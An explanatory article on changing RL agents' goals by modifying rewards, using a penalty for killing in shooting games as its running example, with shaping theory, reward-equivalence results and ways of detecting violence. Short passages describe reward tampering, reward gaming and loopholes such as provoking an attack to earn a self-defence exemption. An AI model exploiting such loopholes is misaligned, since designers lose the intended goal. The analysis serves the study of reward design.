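# Changing an RL agent's goal by modifying its reward: penalising violence in shooting games

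## What changing the reward changes, and what it leaves alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings respond and it receives a number, the reward. Training makes behaviour that collects a high total reward more likely, without anyone telling the agent which moves are right. In a video game the reward is usually the points the game awards, so an agent trained on a shooting game learns, if training succeeds, to shoot whatever earns points.

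Designers can use reward modification to seek different behaviour from an agent without changing the game. At each step, code replaces the game's reward or adds something to it, while the game runs as before. If the new reward takes points away for each kill, the agent faces the same corridors, enemies and weapons with a different goal. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a toolkit for altering the Atari 2600 games that researchers use as a test bed, mentions using this method to get peaceful play out of a violent game.

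### The parts of the problem

Researchers usually describe such a game as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's present action, not on how the agent got there. The process has five parts, written (S, A, P, R, γ):

- **S**, the states: every situation the game can be in, including where the player, the enemies and the bullets are.
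- **A**, the actions: the moves open to the agent, such as left, right or fire.
- **P**, the dynamics: for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The chance that a shot kills its target belongs here.
- **R**, the reward function: the rule that produces the number after each step.
- **γ** (gamma), the discount factor: a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it.

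A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish), with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Both the game and the policy may involve chance, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, while a large γ gives more weight to future ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 8.1 if it arrives on the third step and 5.9 on the sixth.

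Whether the reward R depends on the next state matters when penalising violence. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) defines reward as a function of the state and action, R(s, a). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) also includes the next state, R(s, a, s′). Pulling a trigger is an action, but a death is a change from one state to the next, and shots can miss. The two forms are equivalent for finding the best policy, since R(s, a) can average the reward over the possible next states. But to penalise deaths and not shots, the code has to check what each shot did.

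### The guard example

A small game illustrates all this. An agent has to reach an exit worth 10 points, and a guard stands on the short route. Killing the guard earns 5 points, and the discount factor is 0.9. Three policies are worth comparing.

If the agent kills the guard on the first step, it earns 5 and reaches the exit on the third step, for a return of 5 + 0.9² × 10 = 13.1. If it walks round the guard, it reaches the exit on the sixth step, for a return of 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. If it stands still, it earns 0.

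Killing the guard is therefore the best policy, both because the kill itself earns reward and because it gets the agent to the exit three steps sooner. An agent that learns to shoot the guard has correctly learned to maximise the reward it was given.

Now suppose the designer changes one number, so that a kill costs 5 points and no longer earns 5. The return from killing the guard falls to −5 + 8.1 = 3.1. Walking round still yields 5.9, and it is now the best policy. (The −5 is an arbitrary figure, and not every negative number would have done the job.)

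### Same effects, different best policy

The designer has replaced (S, A, P, R, γ) with (S, A, P, R′, γ), which changes only how the available policies rank. The agent can still shoot, and the long way round is no shorter. A bullet kills the guard as reliably as before, and a policy of shooting still leads to the exit on the third step.

Barreto and colleagues study this case, a family of tasks that share everything except the reward, and remark that what separates the tasks is "essentially the agent's goal". Their algebra makes the division of labour visible. They describe each step by a list of features and write the reward as a weighted sum of those features. The expected return of a policy then splits into two factors. One is the discounted count of how often each feature will turn up under that policy, which they call the successor features. The other is the list of weights. For the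 guard example two features are enough, "the guard died on this step" and "the agent reached the exit on this step":

| Policy | Discounted kills | Discounted exits | Return if a kill pays 5 | Return if a kill costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 1 | 0.81 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| Walk round | 0 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns of counts depend only on the game, the policy and the discount factor, so changing the reward does not alter them. Barreto and colleagues compare the reward to the prices of a manufacturer's goods, which can change while the production line stays the same. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the same split, in which a policy's value combines a reward-free measure of which states the policy will visit with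 the reward of each of those states.

The table also shows that the method depends on the designer's list of features. If the list had no entry for the guard's death, no choice of weights would penalise it.

An agent that learned to shoot under the old reward keeps shooting when the reward changes, because the reward affects its policy only through more training. Hu and colleagues note that standard methods typically need a new policy whenever the objective changes, and they try to avoid this. They train a four-legged robot in simulation without any task, so that it learns which states follow from which behaviour. When someone later supplies a reward function, the system uses it to score a sample of stored states, then computes from those scores a short vector that selects a suitable policy. The selected policies ran on the physical robot with no further training.

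This works well only if the agent explored well beforehand. When the robot explored by picking behaviours at random, its experience stopped becoming more varied, it performed worse on later tasks, and its feet dragged. Similarly, in the guard example, an agent that has never tried the long way round has no peaceful route to switch to, however the designer changes the rewards.

For a case closer to the games in question, there is an experiment by Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*. They needed several agents with recognisably different strategies, to find out whether explanations help people tell such agents apart, and they got them by changing the reward in Ms. Pac-Man. One agent trained on the normal score, which pays most for eating ghosts while they are blue and vulnerable. Another received positive reward only for eating power pills. A third got 1 point for every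 step on which a ghost did not kill it. Huber and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively different behaviour, in a game whose rules were the same for all three. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the ghost-avoiding agent also used a different learning algorithm and trained for ten million steps where the others had five million. But the two agents that shared an algorithm and a training budget differed only in what paid. (Whether an agent like this has the reward as its goal, or has picked up something that merely went along with the reward during training, is a further question.)

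### Three ways to alter a game

Changing the reward is one of several things a researcher can do to a game, and from the outside the results can look alike. Atari's source code is not public, so HackAtari works by overwriting the memory of the emulated console while the game runs. Delfosse and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Altering the state at each step.** The code keeps overwriting certain memory cells, so that an enemy never appears or an object never moves. In one version of Pong the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is on its way to the agent.
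- **Altering the state at reset.** The code intervenes once, at the start of an episode, for instance to swap the level layout or to put the player somewhere new.
- **Altering the reward at each step.** The code changes the number the agent receives, in order to change the goal. Their illustration is "encouraging peaceful policies in shooting games", and they add that one could also discourage the use of ammunition.

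Only a change to the reward alters R in the decision process. Overwriting the state at each step usually changes P, the effects of actions, though some overwrites only change appearances, such as the colour of the cars in a traffic game. A change at reset alters the distribution of starting states, which has no symbol in the five-part definition but which Hu and colleagues list separately.

In the guard example, the designer could get a recording in which nobody dies by deleting the guard, starting the agent on the far side of him, or penalising the kill. Deleting the guard or moving the start makes the killing impossible or pointless, so the resulting behaviour is no evidence of restraint. The agent trained with a penalty for killing had a guard within range and a shorter route behind him, and it took the longer route. If the aim is an agent that passes up violence when violence is available,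 only the version with the penalty tests for that.

A modification's name is a poor guide to which kind of change it makes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations over more than 33 games. One of them, for the river-flying game River Raid, lets the player shoot only when there is no way to avoid an obstacle. An agent fires less in that version because the gun mostly doesn't work. HackAtari's successor, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), rebuilds the Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. For the maze game Alien, it includes a modification called "dont_kill", which punishes the agent for shooting and killing, and another called "pacifist_mode", in which the aliens are never frightened and the player can only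 evade them. Despite its name, "pacifist_mode" changes the dynamics, and an agent could play it without having learned anything about sparing aliens. Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs towards her captive joey past hostile monkeys, has a version for each kind of change: one penalises punching, one removes the monkeys, and one starts the player on the second floor.

The JAXtari paper recommends that benchmark results keep reward changes separate from changes to the game's dynamics or appearance, because changing the objective can make comparisons ambiguous. In the guard example, an agent that walks round earns 5.9 under either reward, which is less than half the maximum under the original reward but the maximum under the modified one. A drop in the original score after a reward change may therefore be intended, whereas a drop after a change in the game's appearance suggests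 that the agent had learned something brittle.

An agent can also interfere with the mechanism that produces its reward, for example by overwriting the code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes it from gaming a reward function as written.

### Why researchers do it

The most practical reason to change the reward is that a game's own score often rewards the wrong thing. According to its manual, Kangaroo is about saving the joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as much as pursuing that goal, so agents stay and fight. Reducing the reward for punches and increasing it for reaching the joey brings the reward back into line with the game's goal. In Skiing, the agent gets a single score at the end of the run, combining its speed and the gates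 it missed, and learns almost nothing from it. Giving a reward for each gate as the skier passes through it fixes this and leaves the course unchanged.

Another reason to change the reward is to find out whether an agent can learn restraint, and how much performance it loses by doing so. Delfosse and colleagues mention reward changes as a way to examine how well agents fit human values, for example by reducing the incentive for aggression in shooting games. The same technique can also encourage violence. JAXtari includes a modification for the space game Gravitar that penalises each shot and gives extra reward for each kill, which should favour accurate shooting.

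Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* advises that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. Whether a penalty for killing the guard goes against this advice depends on what the designer cares about. If the designer wants the guard to survive, his death belongs in the reward just as reaching the exit does, and the original score was incomplete. If the designer only wants the agent to take a particular route, the penalty is an instruction about method, and an odd way to get the agent to take that route.

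Finally, games let researchers study badly written goals without harming anyone. The standard framework assumes that the designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues question that assumption, and separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. When the two differ, an agent can do very well by the observed reward and badly by the intended one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls it reward gaming when an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In a shooting game, a researcher can write such a mistake on purpose, or write a penalty in good faith and see which violent acts it misses.

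## Which changes to a reward alter the goal

A designer can change the reward on every step without changing the agent's goal. The goal depends on how policies' total returns compare, so a change that shifts every policy's return by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number is also harmless. If all the rewards in the guard example double, killing the guard returns 26.2, walking round returns 11.8 and standing still returns 0, in the same order as before. A negative multiplier turns the order upside down. (Reward clipping, which cuts off each reward at a fixed maximum and minimum, is not multiplication and has no such guarantee. With a maximum of 1, a kill worth 5 and an exit worth 10 pay the same.)

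### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards as hints, to speed up learning without changing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds this to the reward on every step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

They proved that adding this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. Their converse result is that, without further assumptions about the game, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out best. Such a reward has no guarantee covering every game, but it can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular one. In the guard example, taking 1 point off the kill is not a difference of potentials, yet shooting remains the best policy by 6.2 points.

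The proof takes a few lines, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for episodes that end. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The added rewards, with discounting, sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The opening bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the next one contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every state between the start and the end, and the sum collapses like a telescope to

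γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent has no influence over Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. It does influence γⁿΦ(sₙ), because its actions decide where and when the episode ends. The designer therefore has to set Φ to 0 wherever an episode ends. Every return then drops by exactly Φ(s₀), and the order of the policies stays the same. (In a game that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and takes the leftover term with it, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials have some upper and lower limit.)

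Grześ shows what can happen if the potential isn't 0 when an episode ends. An agent can choose between two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent's current state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. Stopping at a time limit also counts as ending the episode, so the potential has to be 0 in whatever state the agent occupies then.

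Hints of other kinds have gone wrong in practice. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen describes an agent that learned to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but forgot to punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen simplifies this to a row of states in which each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and moving forwards adds a bonus of 3. A move forwards then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent can gain a point every time it goes forwards and back, without ever reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 per state gives the same bonus for moving forwards but subtracts 3 for moving back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps round a loop can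 still earn a positive shaping reward, but the loop can't become profitable if it wasn't already.

### A penalty that changes nothing

Suppose the designer in the guard example sets Φ = 8 while the guard is alive, and Φ = 0 once he is dead or the episode has ended. On the step that kills him, the added reward is 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8, so the reward for that step falls from 5 to −3. Anyone reading the rewards step by step would take this for a penalty on killing.

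But the peaceful route also loses reward. On each of its first five steps the guard is still alive, and the added reward is 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8. On the sixth step the agent reaches the exit, the potential falls to 0 and the agent loses 8, which discounting reduces to 4.7. The five earlier losses add up to 3.3 after discounting, so the total loss is 8. Killing the guard now returns 5.1 and walking round returns −2.1, so shooting still returns 7.2 more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves in general that every policy starting from a state s loses exactly Φ(s).

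If the designer had forgotten to set the potential to 0 at the exit, the goal would have changed, because the agent would have received a bonus for finishing with the guard alive. The peaceful route would have kept 0.9⁶ × 8, or about 4.3, and the gap would have shrunk to 2.9. With a potential of 14 instead of 8, the same mistake would have made walking round the best policy.

Shaping does affect how an agent learns. Many agents keep Q-values, which are running estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose starting estimates are higher by Φ. In the guard example, the starting estimate would be 8 for every move made while the guard lives. Such an agent might try the kill once, lower its estimate to the 5 points it received,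 and settle on walking round at 5.9 because it never tries the kill again. It would look peaceful only because it hadn't finished learning, and more exploration would end the peaceful behaviour.

Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to arbitrary rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one group published a method for converting any reward into a potential-based form, and that another group later showed the conversion can change the best policy. A designer who wants less violence would not want the guarantee anyway, because a penalty that has it can never turn a peaceful policy into the best one.

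### Adding a constant to every step

Designers sometimes subtract a point from an agent's reward at every step so that it finishes sooner. The total penalty depends on how long the episode lasts, even though the penalty per step is the same whatever the agent does. The three-step route past the dead guard incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or about 2.7, while the six-step route round him incurs about 4.7. The penalty therefore increases the advantage of shooting from 7.2 to about 9.2.

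A positive constant has the opposite bias. At +2 per step, an agent that stands still forever collects 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, which is more than it would get from either way of reaching the exit.

| Policy | Original reward | With the potential of 8 | −1 per step | +2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 13.1 | 5.1 | 10.4 | 18.5 |
| Walk round | 5.9 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 15.3 |
| Stand still | 0 | −8 | −10 | 20 |

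Walking round is never the best policy here, whatever the constant. It scores higher than shooting only once the constant reaches about 3.6 points per step, and by then standing still scores far higher than both.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also undo a penalty that was working. With a penalty of 5 points per kill, the return is 5.9 for walking round and 3.1 for shooting. An additional penalty of 1.5 per step changes these returns to about −1.1 and −1.0, so the agent should go back to shooting. A designer who adds a per-step penalty after choosing a kill penalty therefore needs to recalculate the returns.

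Grześ's leftover term explains these results. A potential of 10 in every state, including the final one, adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on each step, so a constant penalty is shaping that violates the requirement of zero potential in the final state. The leftover is 7.3 for the short route and 5.3 for the long one, so the gap between the routes' returns grew by 2. If all episodes are the same length, or none end, the leftover is the same for all policies and the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

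### When two rewards are equivalent

For a game with finitely many states and fixed dynamics, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete list of the reward changes that keep all policies in the same order: positive scaling, potential shaping, and "S′-redistribution", where S′ stands for the next state. Two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

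Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If half of all shots kill, a penalty of 10 per death averages 5 per shot, so every policy has the same expected return as it would under a fixed penalty of 5 per shot. This equivalence depends on how often shots kill. If the guards put on armour and only one shot in ten kills, the penalty per death averages 1 per shot, while the fixed penalty is still 5.

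Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that for any reward, there is another that is equivalent in the training game but has any average values we choose for the actions whose effects differ in a new game. They study rewards that a program learns from data, where nobody chose between the equivalent versions. A designer writing a penalty by hand can choose, and if they care about deaths, a penalty on deaths is the version that still fits that goal when the weapons change.

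Preserving only the best policy is a weaker requirement than preserving the whole order of policies. If reaching the exit with the guard alive earned −1 point instead of 10, shooting the guard would still be best, but walking round the guard would fall below standing still. An agent that found the optimum would behave the same under either reward. In practice, training often stops short of the optimum, so the 2022 paper suggests that preserving the whole order may be the prudent choice.

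### How far apart two rewards are

Subtracting one reward from another at each step is a poor way to compare their goals. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a large difference without changing which policies it prefers. A tiny reward and its negative differ very little at each step, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. A useful measure has to give a distance of zero to rewards that look different but define the same goal.

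*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced such a measure, called EPIC. It removes any potential shaping from the two rewards, then measures how well they correlate. The paper also bounds the regret, which is the return an agent loses under one reward when it optimises the other. In the guard example, an agent trained with the −5 penalty walks round the guard and loses 7.2 of a possible 13.1 under the original reward.

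The 2023 paper's measure, STARC, removes both shaping and redistribution from a reward, then rescales it. The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. To test it, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for STARC, with otherwise matching settings.

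Distance estimates are less accurate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the same reward with its sign reversed was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a designer could not have used the raw figure to tell whether a modification had changed the goal.

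These measures also don't show whether a change went in the right direction, since a bonus for killing can be as far from the original reward as a penalty. And closeness to a reference reward is useful only to the extent that the reference captures the intended goal. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which benchmarks methods that use language models to write reward functions, nine of the 67 policies trained to walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural.

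### What a reward without memory cannot express

All the rewards so far are Markov rewards, which depend on the present state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on anything earlier. Some goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward. One example is the rule "at most one kill per episode" in a game with two rooms and a guard in each, where the state records which room the agent is in but not what happened in the other one.

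If a kill in the first room adds x to the return and a kill in the second room adds y, then sparing both guards returns 0, killing one returns x or y, and killing both returns x + y. The rule allows one kill, so a single kill in either room shouldn't lower the return, and neither x nor y can be negative. But then x + y can't be negative either, so killing both guards ranks at least as high as sparing both. The designer can rank killing both last by penalising every kill, but this also ranks one kill below none, which is stricter than the rule the designer wanted.

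Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show that the problem is widespread. They let a designer state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and for each format they find tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. They also give an efficient algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. Random sets are not much like the goals people have, so we can infer little about shooting games from the exact shares.

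Even with this limit, any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A designer who wants the agent to walk round the guard, and has no view about the alternatives, can always find a reward that makes doing so optimal. Such a reward may not exist if the designer also wants several policies to count as equally good, or cares how the failures rank.

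Adding the number of kills so far to the state, alongside the room, makes the one-kill rule's reward Markov again. The reward can then be 0 for the first kill and −10 for each later one. The agent must also observe the count. Otherwise, the same shot in the same room sometimes earns −10 and sometimes 0, for no reason the agent can observe.

A reward machine is a systematic way of doing this. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a machine with a finite number of internal states that moves between them when certain events happen and gives a reward as it moves. For the one-kill rule it needs three internal states: no kills, one kill, and more than one. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping just enough memory for ordinary learning algorithms to work. In its example, an agent has to fetch equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, and is rewarded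 only on reaching the market, so the machine has to record which metal the agent is carrying. ("Restraining bolts", which impose logical rules on a learning agent, also track the rule's progress alongside the game.) The added memory makes the learning problem larger. Three internal states can mean up to three times as many situations to learn about, and a rule that depended on every detail of the past would need a record of all of it.

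The original guard example needs no such addition because there is only one guard and the state already shows whether he is alive. But in a game where enemies keep reappearing, it may be impossible to tell from the screen how many the agent has killed.

### The reward hypothesis

Behind all this is a claim that the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis: that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to establish exactly when it is true. They begin with a designer's preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories. A Markov reward can represent those preferences, they prove, if and only if five conditions hold:

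- **Completeness.** For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when both carry the same chance of turning into C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, and has no other effect.

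Different ordinary-sounding rules about violence break different conditions. The one-kill rule breaks the last one. Killing and sparing the guard in the second room are equally acceptable on their own, but sparing is strictly better if the agent has already killed someone. Discounting can't account for this change, because it can shrink an existing preference but not create one. The problem arises because the state doesn't record the earlier kill, so adding a kill counter to the state fixes it.

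A limit on the average number of kills violates independence, and a counter doesn't help, because the limit applies across many episodes. Suppose the designer wants the most points while allowing an average of at most 0.5 kills per episode. Walking round (no kills, 5.9 points) is then better than shooting (one kill, 13.1 points), which exceeds the limit. But if each is mixed half and half with walking round, the preference reverses, because the mixture that includes shooting averages 0.5 kills and 9.5 points, which is within the limit and scores more than walking round alone. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example.

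An absolute ban on killing violates continuity. If no number of points can justify a killing, then leaving peacefully with nothing is better than any gamble with a chance of a killing, however many points the other outcome offers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that giving up continuity leaves a list of rewards in order of priority, where the agent compares policies by kills first and uses points only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking of policies, or the goal of maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold.

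Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether one thinks a sensible goal must meet the five conditions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that living things don't meet them. An animal has several drives at once, each with its own set point, and the paper holds that no single reward maximised on average can capture such drives. Abel and Ho (2026) argue instead, in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. On that view, the doubled reward and the reward with the potential of 8 both express the original goal, in which the guard dies.

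Abel and Ho also point to work that lets agents be given a wider range of goals, including keeping a total within a certain range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) builds on the conditions of Bowling and colleagues to handle goals about the whole spread of possible returns, not only their average. The one-kill rule is a range goal that keeps the total number of kills between 0 and 1.

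## Deciding what counts as violence and detecting it

A penalty for killing works only if some code, called the detector, can determine on every step whether the agent has killed. Before choosing a detector, the designer has to decide what it should detect. In the guard example a kill is one unambiguous event, but in most shooting games an agent can also miss, wound, set traps, start fights between other characters, or stand by while somebody dies.

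### Choices in the definition

Each row below is a rule that a designer might write, with one policy that the rule permits and one that it forbids.

| The rule penalises | A policy it permits | A policy it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Every shot fired | Beat the guard to death | Shoot the lock off a door |
| Every hit on a character | Fire over the guard's head to scare him off | Wound the guard and run past |
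| Every kill, whoever the target | Wound the guard and run past | Shoot the guard dead |
| Kills of neutral characters only | Kill every hostile guard | Shoot a bystander who is in the way |
| Every kill except in self-defence | Step into view, let the guard fire first, then kill him | Shoot the guard in the back |
| Kills with the agent's own weapons | Lure the guard into a pit | Shoot the guard dead |
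| Kills the agent causes by any means | Walk past a guard who is bleeding to death | Lure the guard into a pit |
| Any death the agent could have prevented | Stop to bandage the guard | Walk past a guard who is bleeding to death |

Shots are easy to count but a poor measure of harm. *VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests AI models on commercial games, describes an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, that cleared the first room of *Doom II* and then kept firing until it ran out of ammunition. Its notes recorded an enemy as still alive. A penalty on shots would have applied to all this extra firing, and a penalty on kills to none of it. Penalising kills suits a designer who cares about the enemies' survival, but not one who cares about how readily the agent shoots.

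An exemption for self-defence can reward provocation. Suppose the −5 in the guard example applies only if the guard hasn't fired yet, and an exempt kill earns nothing. An agent that spends one step drawing his fire, survives, and then kills him reaches the exit on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, compared with 5.9 for walking round him. Some games also leave the player no peaceful option. *Playing Pacifism* (Budac, 2021), a thesis on non-violent play, gives the example of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where players could avoid killing almost everywhere except in the boss fights. In such a game, the designer has to exempt the forced kills or accept that a fully peaceful agent can't finish.

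It is harder to decide which indirect harm counts as violence. In 1998 players who raced through *Doom* added a category called "UV pacifist", where UV stands for the game's Ultra-Violence difficulty level. Budac reports that the rules forbid shooting, punching or chainsawing monsters, or hurting them with exploding barrels or crushing machinery. But players may trick monsters into fighting each other. They may also kill a monster by teleporting into the space it occupies, provided this was unintentional. Someone watching a recording can make a fair guess about whether a player meant to do this, but a reward function would need a measurable proxy for intention.

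One way to separate causing a death from allowing it is to ask whether the victim would have died if the agent had stood still. A designer can sometimes test this by replaying an episode with the agent standing still and seeing who survives. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version of *Doom* for training agents that makes such replays possible, because its synchronous modes, in which the game waits for each decision, run deterministically. The replays take extra computation, and the test has the odd consequence that a guard who hears footsteps, goes to look and falls down a shaft counts as the agent's victim.

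### NetHack's pacifists

The dungeon game NetHack turns a definition of non-violence into something a program can check. The game tracks voluntary challenges called conducts, including pacifism. The *Conduct* chapter of its guidebook says that a pacifist "refuses to cause the death of any other monster", and explains this as any death for which the player would get experience, the points that make a character stronger. The program can then check whether a death would earn the player experience instead of having to decide what caused it.

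The player gets no experience when a pet kills something, so pets may kill freely. NetHackWiki lists other deaths that the pacifist conduct allows. A pacifist may wipe out an entire species by magic, kick a monster onto a trap (as long as the kick itself isn't fatal), or let monsters die in pits dug earlier. A pacifist may also reflect a wand blast back at the attacker, but not Medusa's gaze. Accidentally bumping into a gecko can kill it and break the conduct.

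Experienced players plan around these rules. NetHackWiki recommends acquiring an Archon, a pet so strong that with good equipment it quickly kills nearly everything the player meets. Players can also hit a monster themselves until it is almost dead and let the pet finish it. *Voluntary challenges in NetHack 3.4* explicitly states that pacifists may hit monsters. NetHackWiki notes that pets can even attack monsters the game marks as peaceful without any penalty to their owner. This is part of the fun for human players, but a designer who copied the rule into a reward function would let the agent use pets to kill any number of monsters without penalty.

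The game's tally of dead monsters, by contrast, overstates the player's kills. Jistanidiot (2007) complained in a forum post, *It says I killed the Oracle, but I didn't I sware*, that the game had listed the Oracle among the player's kills. A recording showed that a pet ogre king had killed the Oracle, and another user replied that the player gets credit for every monster that dies. A penalty based on experience would therefore miss all the pet's victims, while one based on the tally would penalise the agent even for deaths it had nothing to do with.

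### Reading the game's own records

The detectors that need the least computation use information the game already holds. In an Atari game, a detector can read the console memory that HackAtari overwrites. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, call this possible but complex. Somebody has to work out what each memory cell means, and a cell that shows whether a guard is alive may not show who killed him. The score is easier to find, but a 5-point increase indicates a kill only if nothing else in the game adds 5 points.

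Some environments list the objects present at each step, with their positions. A detector can compare two successive lists and treat a missing enemy as dead, but enemies can disappear for other reasons. In a scrolling game, an enemy that leaves the screen might look dead. In NetHack, a monster that follows the player to a new level vanishes without being killed if there is no free square for it. The detector can also miss a kill. A NetHack monster with a life-saving charm comes back after a fatal blow, so it would stay on the list even though the blow breaks the pacifist conduct.

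A game engine can report events directly. In ViZDoom, the designer writes a script that attaches rewards to events such as "killing a monster" or "getting hurt". The simplest scenario described by Kempka and colleagues gives 101 points for killing a monster and takes away 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action, so the script already distinguishes kills from missed shots. ViZDoom also provides the player's health and ammunition. A fall in ammunition reveals a gunshot, but not a punch or a chainsaw attack. Event detectors miss anything that wasn't scripted. For example, a script that checks for deaths by the agent's bullets would miss a death caused by an exploding barrel.

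When the designer has access to the game engine, this is the detector to start with, because its mistakes mostly come from gaps in the definition of violence that the designer can find and fix. Many commercial games don't give that access, so Schmid and Frosio looked for a way to get rewards from the on-screen image alone.

### Human labels and learned classifiers

People can recognise violence on a screen without access to the game's code, but they are slow. For *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026), also by Schmid and Frosio, an operator watched a replay at 10 frames per second and pressed the space bar whenever the answer to a question was yes. The test set covered about four and a half minutes of play, but each agent in ViZDoom's basic experiment trained for 600,000 steps, which would take nearly 17 hours to check at 10 steps per second. People therefore usually label a sample and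 train a classifier to label the rest.

In *Gameplay Highlights Generation* (2025), Edithal, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company AMD built such a classifier to find exciting moments in shooting games. Testers marked 4,408 events in video from five games, including kills, deaths, reloads and grenade throws. The researchers then further trained an existing video-recognition model to sort one-second clips by event. It identified about 93% of kills and 99% of the player's own deaths, but a penalty on violence depends more on detecting kills. Many games mark the player's death with a change of scene or large text, whereas a kill rarely gets such a clear signal.

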